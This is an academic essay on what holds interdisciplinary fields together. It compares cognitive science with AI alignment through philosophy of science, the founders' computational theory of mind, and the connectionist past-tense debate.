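# Shared Theory and Shared Problem as What Holds an Interdisciplinary Field Together: Cognitive Science and AI Alignment

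## What could hold an interdisciplinary field together?

In an interdisciplinary field, people from different disciplines study a common subject. Such fields are harder to keep together than ordinary disciplines because members who lose interest can usually return to a home department with its own journals and jobs. Members may stay because they accept the same theory of the subject, or because they want the same problem solved, while disagreeing about almost everything else. Cognitive science and AI alignment are useful for comparing these explanations because people often describe cognitive science as a field built on a theory and alignment as one built around a problem.

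Cognitive science is the study of the mind by several disciplines. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003), one of the field's founders, lists six: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. Miller dates the idea to a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in September 1956, but the field became organised only in the late 1970s, when its journal, *Cognitive Science*, first appeared (1977) and its annual meeting began (1979). People usually credit the computational theory of mind with uniting the field. This theory claims that thinking is computation over mental representations (internal states that stand for something and that the system uses as such).

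AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Researchers disagree about what this covers, including whose intentions count and whether following instructions is enough. The field took its present name in the 2010s. Most of its members come from machine learning, and others come from philosophy, mathematics, economics and cognitive science. A typical question is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check themselves. Alignment is usually described as having a shared problem but no shared theory, and both claims are open to doubt.

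### Theories and problems

A shared theory is a set of claims about the subject matter that most members of a field accept and build on. An example is the chromosome theory of heredity, according to which genes lie on the chromosomes. In the early twentieth century, geneticists bred organisms and recorded how traits passed from parents to offspring, while cytologists looked at cells under the microscope. Geneticists had no way to find out where in the organism the genes were, but cytologists did, and the theory gave each group a reason to care about the other's results. *Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) uses the chromosome theory to illustrate how a theory can bridge two fields.

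A shared problem is a question or practical task that members of a field want answered or solved, whatever theories they hold. One example is how a protein folds into its three-dimensional shape. Brigandt's *Integration in Biology* describes how physicists model the thermodynamics of folded and unfolded proteins, chemists vary the conditions under which proteins fold in the test tube, and biologists study folding inside living cells, where other molecules take part. Each model captures only part of the process. The question of how proteins fold distinguishes these researchers as a group, since thousands of chemists who don't study folding accept much of the same chemistry.

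Shared theory and shared problems are harder to separate than these two examples suggest. Only someone who already believes that genes exist would ask where they are, so a theory can create the problem that people then share. A statement of a problem can also contain theoretical assumptions that nobody notices. For example, someone who asks which computations the mind performs has already accepted much of an answer to what thinking is.

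### Methods, institutions, money and opponents

Shared methods, as well as a shared theory or problem, may hold a field together. In *Cognitive Science: Interdisciplinarity Now and Then*, Schunn, Crowley and Okada classified articles in the field's journal from three periods between 1977 and 1995. They found that about a sixth combined computer simulation with experimental data, the home methods of computer science and psychology. But methods can also keep people apart. Schunn and colleagues point out that researchers who cannot agree on what counts as acceptable data are unlikely to join the same societies.

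Institutions such as journals, societies and degree programmes give people somewhere to meet, but rival institutions can draw them away. In the first five years of the journal *Cognitive Science*, 41% of first authors worked in computer science departments. That share later fell, and Schunn and colleagues think this was probably because the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1979, offered computer scientists their own journal and conference. If they are right, part of the field's membership changed for reasons that had little to do with theories of the mind.

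Funding can also help hold a field together. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, gave several universities grants for cognitive science on the condition that they use them to promote communication between disciplines. Miller recalls that seminars and symposia flourished for several years, and regrets that the foundation did not follow up on the programme.

Finally, a common opponent may hold a field together. For cognitive science this was behaviourism, the doctrine that a scientific psychology must confine itself to observable behaviour. Miller thought that psychology could not join the new field until it had broken with that doctrine. But an opponent can unite people only while it remains a threat, and by Miller's own account behaviourism mainly influenced experimental psychologists in the United States. Opposition to it does not obviously explain why a computer scientist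 or an anthropologist would have joined.

### Four accounts of how research hangs together

Philosophers of science have mostly asked what holds a single science together over time, and their answers differ in how much weight they put on theory. The most famous answer is Thomas Kuhn's. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a science spends most of its time in a settled condition he called "normal science". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, scientists in that condition agree on concepts, on which problems are worth pursuing, and on model solutions that guide new ones. Kuhn called what they share a "paradigm". Critics complained that the word was ambiguous, and he later offered "disciplinary matrix" for the broad sense, which includes fundamental laws, beliefs about what exists, standards of good research and exemplary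 problems. Scientists live with many anomalies, which are observations that do not fit the paradigm, and even severe ones do not make them abandon it until they have a replacement. A field with no agreed concepts, methods or model solutions is "pre-paradigmatic".

In Kuhn's account, theory and problem come together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* counts supplying puzzles among the functions of a paradigm, so there is little reason to ask which of the two unites a field. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kuhn meant the pattern he described for natural sciences such as physics and chemistry, and did not expect to find it in the social sciences or the humanities. Applying it to a field that runs from anthropology to computer science is therefore somewhat questionable.

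Imre Lakatos wanted an account that made scientific change look more rational. His unit of analysis is the research programme, which has a "hard core" of claims that its members will not give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it. When a prediction fails, members adjust the belt and leave the core alone. The programme is progressive if the adjustments yield new empirical content and observation then confirms some of it; otherwise it is degenerating. Critics have judged cognitive science a failure by this standard. But nobody has a good measure of empirical content, so two observers can look at the same series of adjustments and disagree about whether it amounts to progress.

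Larry Laudan held that nothing in a science is beyond revision. He defined a research tradition as a long-lived family of theories that share assumptions about what the domain contains and how to investigate it, and several can coexist in one field. Problem-solving drives change, and sometimes the best way to solve a problem is to alter the tradition's core assumptions. Laudan argued that Aristotelians stayed in their tradition when they dropped the doctrine that motion in a void is impossible, as did Newtonians when they dropped the demand that all matter have inertial mass. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that if everything can change, it becomes arbitrary to say when one tradition has ended and another has begun.

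The disagreement between Lakatos and Laudan affects how we describe changes in a field. Suppose that most psychologists stopped believing that thought consists of rule-governed operations on symbols, but still believed that it is computation of some kind. If the claim about symbols belonged to the hard core, they would have left the programme on Lakatos's account. Laudan could describe the same event as a change within one tradition.

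Darden and Maull define a field by a central problem, a domain of facts that bear on it, general expectations about what a solution will look like, and a set of techniques. Concepts, laws and theories belong to the field "sometimes, but not always". At a given moment, a field may contain no theory, several competing theories or one successful theory. In genetics, the problem was to explain patterns of inheritance, and the technique was artificial breeding. T. H. Morgan and his associates worked out the theory of the gene to try to solve this problem, which the field already had.

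Darden and Maull's account only partly supports the view that problems hold fields together, because it also requires shared techniques. They count as members of a new field only those who used its techniques on its central problem, which excludes people who worked on the same problem in other ways. An interdisciplinary field brings different techniques to one subject, so on a strict reading six disciplines with a common question might still be six fields. Darden and Maull also set institutions and social factors aside on purpose, because they were interested in conceptual change, so their account doesn't address whether a grant or a journal could have held a field together instead. Later philosophers discuss how a problem might coordinate the work of several disciplines, using the terms "problem agendas" (structured sets of related questions) and "problem-feeding" (the passing of problems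 from one discipline to another).

### Side by side or integrated

How closely the disciplines in a field have to work together is a separate question. The common distinction is between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary research. Alvargonzalez quotes a literature review by Bernard Choi and Anita Pak, who found that multidisciplinary work draws on several disciplines but stays within their boundaries, whereas interdisciplinary work combines the links between them into a coherent whole. They summarize the two as "additive" and "interactive".

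Miller describes a good example of the additive kind. In 1978 a committee from the different disciplines met in Kansas City to report to the Sloan Foundation on the state of cognitive science. After some hours, the experts in each discipline were unwilling to judge the others. Each expert summarised their own field, and the editors patched the summaries together.

Integration need not mean a single theory. The US National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) defines interdisciplinary research as integrating data, techniques, tools, perspectives, concepts "and/or theories". This is broad enough that two laboratories that merged their data would qualify even if they explained the data in incompatible ways. Brigandt likewise separates the integration of data, of methods and of explanations, and notes that biologists achieve all three without reducing one discipline to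 another. Cognitive science's best-known critics, Núñez, Allen and colleagues, conclude in *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019) that it began as a multidisciplinary programme and never became a coherent interdisciplinary field. Whether one agrees depends partly on how much integration one requires.

### Three measures of unity

An interdisciplinary field can have three kinds of unity, which can vary separately. It has conceptual unity when its members use the central terms in the same sense and recognise the same results as good examples of an explanation. It has collaborative unity when members work together across disciplinary lines, and institutional unity when they share training and venues, such as degrees, curricula, societies and journals. A claim that a field has fragmented could mean that it lacks or has lost any of these, so the claim is hard to assess until its author specifies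 which.

Collaboration is the easiest of these to count. In *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community*, Oey, Destefano and colleagues measured it using authorship patterns and topic similarity in contributions to the Cognitive Science Society from 2000 to 2019. Curricula can also be compared. Agreement on concepts is harder to establish, because people can use the same word for years before discovering that they mean different things by it.

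A field can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A hypothetical research centre for city noise employs acoustic engineers, doctors and economists. Nearly every paper has authors from at least two of these professions, so the centre scores high on collaboration. Conceptual unity is low, because by "noise" the engineers mean a level in decibels, the doctors mean sound that disturbs sleep, and the economists mean whatever lowers the price of a flat. The joint papers have a separate section for each meaning. If the university gave the centre its own degree and journal, institutional unity would rise, but the three professions could keep their different definitions.

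Brigandt reports the philosopher William Bechtel's observation that creating modern cell biology integrated several disciplines intellectually but distanced cell biologists institutionally from researchers in other disciplines. In cognitive science, Schunn and colleagues surveyed people who had co-written papers at the annual meetings of 1994 and 1995. Among the papers for which they received replies, 47% in 1994 and 57% in 1995 had authors trained in different disciplines. Those figures are high for a field that critics call fragmented. Yet almost all of the mixed partnerships included a cognitive psychologist or a computer scientist, so a good deal of joint work went on with little participation from philosophers, linguists or neuroscientists.

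### What evidence would favour a theory

To show that a theory holds a field together, one would first have to show that most members accept it, in roughly the same sense and in more than one or two of the disciplines. That alone would be weak evidence, since everyone in the noise centre accepts the physics of sound, but this is not why they work together.

Evidence that the joint work depended on the theory would be more telling. In genetics, breeding results had no particular bearing on what cytologists saw under the microscope until the chromosome theory connected the two, which let geneticists and cytologists correct each other. If interdisciplinary papers in cognitive science depend on the computational theory in this way, the theory helps explain the collaboration. If their arguments would still hold with every mention of the theory deleted, a method, a grant or curiosity about the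 same question would explain the collaboration just as well.

The timing of changes in unity can also help identify their cause. If a shared theory held the field together, unity should decline after members give the theory up, and most among those who gave it up, while money and venues stay much the same. If joint work instead dries up when a grant ends, although everyone still believes the theory, the grant is the better explanation. Cognitive science does not offer a clean test because the Sloan money, the new artificial intelligence association and the revival of connectionism (the modelling of thought with networks of simple, neuron-like units) all fall within about ten years, and any of them could have changed who worked with whom. This is one reason to bring in a second field. If alignment lacks a common theory and does no worse on the three measures, a common theory cannot be necessary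 for unity, though it may still have united cognitive science.

Laudan's examples also suggest that we have to specify which claims make up the theory before we look at the evidence. Otherwise, if a tradition can survive a change in its core, defenders and critics of the theory can always disagree about whether its members abandoned it. The choice of claims matters a great deal for cognitive science. Researchers could keep the broad claim that thinking is computation over representations while giving up the classical claim that this computation is the rule-governed manipulation of symbols, and the field may have depended on only one of these claims.

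## What did the founders of cognitive science agree on?

The closest thing cognitive science has to a founding statement is a sentence in the 1978 Sloan Foundation report, which a committee assembled after meeting in Kansas City. The committee wrote that the field owed its existence to a shared objective, which was to find out what "representational and computational capacities" the mind has and how the brain embodies them (quoted in Gentner, 2019, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*).

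The committee's objective was something to find out, so it described a shared problem, but in the vocabulary of a theory. The cognitive scientist Robert French worded the problem more neutrally. *Psychology Is – and Should Be – Central to Cognitive Science* (Coltheart, 2023) quotes him as saying that the field's one overarching issue is "how the mind works". Someone who believes that minds work without representations could accept French's wording but not the committee's. Still, the committee's sentence leaves open how much of the theory it assumes. A mind could have the capacity to compute, as people do when they add up a bill, even if most thinking were nothing like computation.

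### Four versions of the computational theory

The name "computational theory of mind" covers several claims, and a founder could accept the weaker ones without the stronger.

The weakest claim the founders agreed on is that the mind processes information. It takes information in, transforms and stores it, and uses it to guide behaviour. Herbert Simon, who trained as a political scientist and became a founder of artificial intelligence, described the whole field in these terms. His *Cognitive Science: The Newest Science of the Artificial* (1980) presents cognitive science as the recognition of concerns common to psychology, computer science, linguistics, economics, epistemology and the social sciences, which all study information-processing systems that adapt to their environments. Information processing is not specific to minds, since the description also covers what economics studies.

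A stronger claim is that the mind computes over representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that this combines an account of reasoning with an account of mental states. When someone sees a dog across the road, for example, the claim is that their visual system forms internal states that stand for edges, surfaces and finally the dog, and computes the later ones from the earlier ones. An engineer can use information theory to measure how much information a cable carries without considering what the messages are about. According to the philosopher Radu Bogdan's *History of Cognitive Science*, an essay written around 1990, this is why information theory failed to unify the study of the mind, despite some people's brief hopes.

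The classical version adds that the representations are symbols with a syntax. These symbols are discrete units, like words or the letters in algebra, that combine into larger structures. The rules for transforming these structures depend only on the form and position of the symbols, not on their meaning.

Allen Newell and Simon went further, with a claim about machines as well as people. Their physical symbol system hypothesis, presented in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built out of them, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or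 to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out, as when a computer runs a stored program.

They used "sufficient" to mean that any such system, if it is large enough, could be organised to act intelligently across the range of situations that people can handle. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Only the claim of necessity implies that people think with symbols. Someone who accepted sufficiency alone could expect intelligent machines and still believe that brains work quite differently.

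Newell and Simon regarded the hypothesis as empirical and said it could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, a short, general statement of what kind of cause researchers should look for. What the hypothesis means depends a good deal on what counts as a symbol. The computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, objected that if every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory is a symbol, only a dualist or a mystic would deny that a symbol system is sufficient for intelligence. The hypothesis would then amount to the claim that intelligence can be digitised.

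### Solving an equation with symbols

Newell and Simon's simplest example of intelligent symbol manipulation is solving an equation of the form AX + B = CX + D. Take 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. The system has a test for success, which is that it must produce an expression of the form "X = some number" that makes the equation true. It could try one number after another, but Newell and Simon would not call that intelligent. A better system compares the expression it has with the form it wants, and removes the differences one at a time:

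1. There is an unwanted 2X on the right. Subtracting 2X from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 15.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives 3X = 12.
3. The X has an unwanted 3 in front of it. Dividing both sides by 3 gives X = 4.

With X = 4, both sides of the original equation equal 23, so the expression passes the test.

A machine can follow these rules by reacting to the shapes and positions of the marks, without any concept of a number. Yet each step preserves truth, since any number that satisfies one line also satisfies the next. According to Bogdan, Descartes and Hobbes already thought of reasoning as the manipulation of symbols under rules, but neither could explain how a mechanism with no access to the symbols' meanings could follow rules that fit those meanings. Computers did so routinely, which made it easier to believe that brains do too.

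The General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957, also worked by finding and reducing differences. Newell and Simon report that many of its basic mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. Psychologists in turn wrote programs to model how people solved such problems. As with geneticists and cytologists, a theory gave each side a reason to care about the other's results. If people and machines solve problems by the same kind of process, programmers can look to the transcripts for ways to improve their programs, and psychologists can use the programs to help explain what people said.

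However, researchers can work this way without accepting the theory. Manera and Tirassa (2010) describe how, in the mid-1950s, some disciplines came to see computer simulation as the unifying method for studying the mind, and they distinguish the analogy between minds and computers from the claim that minds are digital computers. Meteorologists simulate storms without believing that storms compute, and a psychologist could simulate memory in the same way. Not everyone in the new field used simulation, either. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998), *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, report that nearly a third of the articles from the journal's first five years contained neither a simulation nor an empirical study.

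### Who held which claim

Newell and Simon held all four claims. Newell argued for the strongest at the first cognitive science conference, in a paper published as *Physical Symbol Systems* (1980), which set out to review "the basis of common understanding between the various disciplines". In the extracts Port selected for students in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, Newell compares the role of this hypothesis to that of evolution in biology. But he presents this as his own view, and he admits that for a quarter of a century the notion had been "always slightly out of focus". He recalls that in the 1950s he and his colleagues insisted that computers manipulate symbols as well as numbers, but they were trying to change people's opinions about computers, not about the mind. If Newell is right, researchers had worked together for decades before anyone stated the hypothesis clearly,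 so it can hardly have been what they agreed on at the start.

Noam Chomsky, whose work on grammar brought linguistics into the field, is Bogdan's main example of someone who treated knowledge as a system of rules operating on symbols. This commits him to the symbolic claim, at least for language, but not to any view about whether a machine could be generally intelligent.

Miller's position is less clear. The report he edited for the Sloan Foundation uses the language of representation and computation but does not mention symbols in its statement of the objective. Five years later, in *A Model Science*, Miller (1983) described half a dozen disciplines "scrambling to establish ownership" of cognition and remarked that computer scientists now defined it "in their own likeness". This suggests he did not think the other disciplines shared that definition.

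The journal was also open to people who rejected the strongest claim. Its first issue of 1980 included a paper by John Searle, printed directly after Simon's (dblp, *Cognitive Science, Volume 4*). That same year, Searle published elsewhere his Chinese Room argument against the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding.

### The case for a core programme

Bogdan gives the fullest argument that a theory united the field. He concedes that cognitive science is "a fairly loose coalition of largely independent disciplines", but argues that a "core program" brought them together and sustained their cooperation. The program's basic question, which Chomsky took from Plato by way of Bertrand Russell, is how people can know so much when their contact with the world is so brief and limited. Its method is to start with a theory of what people know, then ask which structures and processes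 could deliver that knowledge, and only then ask what physical system could run them. It models cognition as the manipulation of symbols according to their syntax. One of its working assumptions is that part of our knowledge is innate. A looser "outer paradigm" around the core supplied it with results and methods, and also produced its challengers.

Bogdan's account explains why some approaches to the mind did not become the basis of the new field. Cybernetics, the study of self-regulating and goal-directed systems, was a promising candidate in the 1940s and 1950s. But its practitioners mostly asked how systems organise themselves to reach their goals, and were less interested in what those systems know and how they represent it. A shared curiosity about minds was apparently not enough to make cybernetics the centre of the field.

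The account has several weaknesses as evidence of agreement, though. Bogdan places those who reject the model, such as the perception psychologist James Gibson, in the outer paradigm, so it is unsurprising that the people in the core agree. He acknowledges that the histories he relies on, by Chomsky and the philosopher John Haugeland, are partisan. And of the four works he cites for the symbolic model, only Jerry Fodor's came out before 1980. The other three, by Chomsky, David Marr and Zenon Pylyshyn, are better evidence of what leading theorists thought once the field existed than of what brought it together.

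The core programme and the Sloan report also differ on the place of the brain. Bogdan counts functionalism as part of the programme's background. Functionalism holds that the nature of cognition lies in the functions a system carries out and that the hardware is irrelevant, but the Sloan committee included the brain in the objective. A neuroscientist who took functionalism seriously would have had little reason to expect their results to matter to the other disciplines, so the theory that drew linguists and computer scientists together may have given neuroscientists a reason to stay away.

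LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences?*, a textbook chapter by Michael Dawson, offers a simpler explanation of the early unity. When the field began in the 1950s, it took its single notion of information processing from the digital computer, which applied rules to symbols. Researchers who said that the mind processes information therefore usually meant that it manipulates symbols. The brain seemed to fit this view too, because a neuron either fires or does not, which researchers could read as a logical "true" or "false".

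If Dawson is right, many people accepted the symbolic claim without having considered an alternative. Such agreement is fragile, because people who have never had to choose between two versions of a theory may disagree once they have to. Newell and Simon counted the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own, but neural networks were already an alternative. Dawson notes that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described them in the 1940s, and that Frank Rosenblatt was building networks that learned from examples by 1958.

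Núñez and colleagues, who are critics of the field, give the best-known recent statement of its founders' aims. They call "cognition is computation" an influential tenet of the cognitive revolution, and say the new science was meant to have a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories. They grant that people held quite different views of its definition and scope. The aim they describe is more modest than a single theory, because a theory of grammar and a theory of memory could be integrated and still be two theories.

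### What Collins and Norman said

The journal's first editorial, written by the psychologist Allan Collins, one of its founders, for the January 1977 issue, gives some evidence on the other side. In the passages Coltheart quotes, the editors say they would probably reject any paper that "belongs exclusively to one of the established disciplines" and would be biased against descriptions of intelligent systems, even excellent ones, that gave no insight into human processing. These passages require work to matter to more than one discipline, but they don't require authors to accept any theory. Yet asking programmers for insight into human processing is reasonable only if programs can provide it, so the editors took at least some similarity between people and computers for granted.

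The papers they printed had more in common than the policy demanded. Judging by the titles in dblp's *Cognitive Science, Volume 1, 1977*, the four research papers in the first issue were about a language for representing knowledge, question answering by people and computers, semantic memory, and artificial intelligence and the study of knowledge. Their authors apparently all worked on how people or machines store and use knowledge, but they came from a narrow range of fields. As Schunn and colleagues document, the journal's subtitle then named only artificial intelligence, psychology and language, and Collins announced a wider scope that included philosophy, neuroscience and cognitive anthropology in 1980.

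In 2019 Gentner sent the critique by Núñez and colleagues to Collins and Donald Norman, a psychologist who had founded the Cognitive Science Society with Collins and the computer scientist Roger Schank. She asked them whether the founders had meant the field to have a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. He argued that no discipline has one, and said he could not imagine a theoretical perspective uniting the neural basis of cognition with the role of metaphor and culture in thought. Collins wrote that he had not thought about the issue, and doubted that Norman or Schank had either. They had simply believed that artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics dealt with related issues, and that a journal about the theoretical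 interactions between them would be useful.

Both replies are evidence against the idea that the founders planned a unified theory, but Collins's is more informative. If he is right, the founders neither intended a common theory nor decided against one. Norman's answer is more emphatic but looks more like a view he formed later. The range he describes, from neuroscience to culture, fits the Sloan report's map of six disciplines, but it is much wider than the scope of the journal he had helped to found in 1977.

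It is hard to know how far to trust memories after forty years. Norman and Collins had some reason to remember modest aims, because they were answering an article that called their field a failure for having no integrated theory, and they had lived through decades of dispute between rival theories. They are also only two people, both psychologists with a strong interest in artificial intelligence. The documents of the time are biased in the opposite direction. The Sloan committee was reporting to the advisers of a foundation that was paying for the field, and it would have been strange to tell them that the disciplines had no common objective. Newell was speaking at a first conference, where people tend to emphasise what they share. I expect these documents exaggerate the unity of the field, and the later recollections probably understate it.

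### The common ground

The documents and the recollections conflict less than they first seem to. Norman denied that there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition, but he could still have believed that thinking is computation over representations. A psychologist and a linguist could both believe this without sharing a theory of how people remember a face or understand a sentence. Neither Norman nor Collins told Gentner that the founders had doubted the representational claim, and the Sloan report, the editorial policy and the contents of the first issue all make sense if the founders took it for granted.

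Of the four claims, the representational one is therefore the strongest that the founders plausibly shared. Most of those in artificial intelligence, and many in linguistics and psychology, also assumed that the representations were symbols, partly because the digital computer was the model available to them. The physical symbol system hypothesis was the view of Newell, Simon and their followers. Even for the representational claim, the evidence comes mainly from psychology, linguistics and artificial intelligence. There is little evidence that the anthropologists and neuroscientists on the Sloan committee's map accepted it, or that it affected their work if they did.

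The representational claim is also the one that the Sloan committee built into its statement of the problem. The founders who accepted that statement shared both a question and part of its answer, so their agreement in the 1970s cannot show which one held them together. Later researchers who kept the question but rejected parts of the answer provide a better test.

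## Did connectionist and Bayesian models abandon the computational theory of mind?

Connectionists kept the founders' question about how the mind works but rejected part of their answer. In the networks connectionists built in the 1980s, it was hard to find anything that looked like a symbol or a rule. Bayesian modellers, who became prominent in the 2000s, described thinking as reasoning with probabilities. Both groups assumed that minds compute, so neither gave up the whole theory. How much they gave up depends on how one reads their models. A network might replace symbols, or might only show how a brain could store them. A Bayesian model might describe what goes on in someone's head, or only the conclusion an ideal reasoner would reach.

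### Units, weights and learning from error

A connectionist network consists of units and the connections between them. Each unit has a level of activation, and each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A unit's net input is the sum of the activations of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection.

The most influential early example is a network that two psychologists, Rumelhart and McClelland, presented in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* in 1986. Its units are either on or off, and chance plays a part in which. A unit with threshold θ switches on with probability

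p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net input − θ)/T))

where T is a constant that controls how much chance matters. A unit whose net input equals its threshold switches on half the time, and one whose net input is far above its threshold almost always does.

To train the network, a learning procedure compares each output unit with the correct answer after every attempt. If a unit is off and should be on, the procedure raises the weights from all the active input units by 1 and lowers the unit's threshold by 1, which makes the unit more likely to switch on next time. If the unit is on and should be off, the procedure does the reverse, and if the unit is right, it changes nothing. The network receives only inputs and correct outputs, without any rule connecting them.

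Rumelhart and McClelland demonstrated this procedure with a toy network of eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern switches on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either unit 7 or unit 8, which makes eighteen possible patterns. The correct output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so that 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays as it is. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, twenty times each, and it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all eighteen patterns. After ten rounds it was wrongly swapping the 7 in the exception for an 8, because seventeen patterns had moved the weights towards swapping and only one had moved them the other way. After 500 rounds it handled both the rule and the exception correctly nearly all the time.

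### The past-tense model

Children learning English go through something similar. At first they use only a few past tenses, mostly of common irregular verbs such as "came", and get them right. Later they begin to say "comed" or "camed", and if an experimenter invents the verb "rick", they will say "ricked". Eventually they go back to "came" and keep the regular ending for new verbs. Many psychologists and linguists concluded that children in the middle stage have learned a rule, since they are unlikely to have picked up "comed" from adults.

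Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network could pass through the same stages without containing a rule. Their main network had 460 input units for a verb's stem and 460 output units for its past tense, and every input unit was connected to every output unit. Each unit stood for a combination of features across three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth.

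They trained the network in two phases. First they presented ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and presented all 420 verbs 190 times each. The network did well on the first ten verbs until the others were added. Its performance on the irregular ones then fell, and for about twenty rounds regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. A graph of its performance on the common irregular verbs has the same U shape as the children's.

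The network's behaviour fits a rule fairly well, but no rule is stored in any of its units or connections. Rumelhart and McClelland compare the network to a honeycomb, an analogy they credit to the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A simple rule describes the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape results from balls of wax pressing against one another, and the rule isn't stored anywhere in the wax.

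### Where the curve came from

Two years later Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, objected that the U-shaped curve came from the training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20% of the verbs in the first phase and 80% in the second, and the network started to over-regularise exactly when the proportion changed. Since the network adjusts to whatever it receives, a different schedule could have produced almost any other curve, including one in which it regularised verbs first and learned the irregular forms later.

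Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated part of this. They admitted that their schedule exaggerated the abruptness of the change, but argued that children can learn the past tense only of verbs they already know well, and that a child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. Regular verbs stayed close to 50% of the children's verb vocabularies throughout, with no rise before the children began to over-regularise. Nouns are an even clearer case, because only 4 of the 25 most common countable nouns in English have irregular plurals, so children never go through a phase in which irregular plurals dominate. Yet Adam, a boy whose speech psychologists recorded for years, said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots", at three years and nine months.

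This is a strong objection to the claim that the network explains why children start to over-regularise, but a weaker argument for rules. Pinker and Prince suggest that a separate rule-learning mechanism might start working later than memory does, but they think it more likely that young children have not yet matched past tenses with their stems. A child who had not matched "came" with "come" would have nothing to learn from, whether by forming rules or by adjusting weights.

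Pinker and Prince also argued that the network was not very good at forming English past tenses. They estimated that it ranked the correct form highest for only about 67% of verb stems, and some of its errors, such as "pang" as the past tense of "ping", were unlike people's. Later networks did much better, and *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) reports that most of the 1988 criticisms no longer apply to an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads in the verb and another writes out its past tense. However, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that forty years of networks have failed to reproduce the pattern of children's over-regularisation. Both conclusions could be right, since a network could master the past tense without learning it as children do.

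McClelland and Patterson looked for evidence that would distinguish rules from networks. They argue that if children learned a rule, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it to every verb alike, regardless of its sound or meaning. But children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and both sound and meaning affect how people use it, as one would expect of a network. However, rule learning would also be gradual if, as Pinker and Prince had already proposed, children collect several candidate rules that gain strength from the verbs that fit them and compete with one another.

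Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate. They thought its main effect was that many researchers turned from abstract descriptions of what speakers know to the statistics of the language people hear.

### What connectionists denied

Pinker and Prince thought the dispute concerned the "central dogma" of cognitive science, that intelligence results from processing symbolic expressions. They distinguished several ways networks might affect this idea. In what they call implementational connectionism, the brain builds symbols and rules out of networks, much as a computer runs a program on circuits, so the classical theory would survive almost intact. In eliminative connectionism, networks replace symbols, and rules are at best rough summaries of what the networks do. Between these positions, networks might lead researchers to discover symbols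 and operations quite unlike the ones they had expected.

Pinker and Prince classed Rumelhart and McClelland as eliminative connectionists. Even on that reading, Rumelhart and McClelland denied less than the label suggests, because their network still computes over representations. It takes a pattern over 460 input units that stands for the stem of a verb and computes from it a pattern that stands for the past tense. At least for the past tense, they denied the classical claim that the computation consists of applying rules to symbols.

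If networks of this kind could account for all of intelligence, Newell and Simon would also have been wrong to say that anything with general intelligence must be a physical symbol system. This would be true even though Rumelhart and McClelland ran their network on a digital computer, which manipulates symbols, because those symbols stood for weights and activations. The classical theory needs symbols that stand for what the person is thinking about.

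### The argument from systematicity

A model of one verb ending could never settle whether thought in general requires symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn offered a more general argument in 1988. It starts from the systematicity of thought, which means that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain related ones. The argument runs roughly as follows:

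1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and the same is true of countless other pairs of thoughts.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of how the mind is organised should explain it.
3. The classical theory explains it. On this theory, the thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, Mary and loving in a certain arrangement, and a mind that can build this arrangement already has everything it needs to build the other.
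4. Connectionism does not explain it. A network can have a pattern of activation for one thought without having separate parts for John, Mary and loving, so nothing about networks in general guarantees that it can have the other thought.
5. Connectionists could design a network whose patterns do have such parts and whose operations depend on them, but they would then have built a classical symbol system out of neurons.

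Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism is at best a theory of how the brain implements symbols. They did not deny that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a language with only four sentences, each relating *a* or *b* to *a* or *b*, to show the difference between reproducing systematic behavior and explaining it. A list of the four sentences would reproduce what speakers can say, but if every speaker turned out to know all four, the list would not explain why nobody knew only three.

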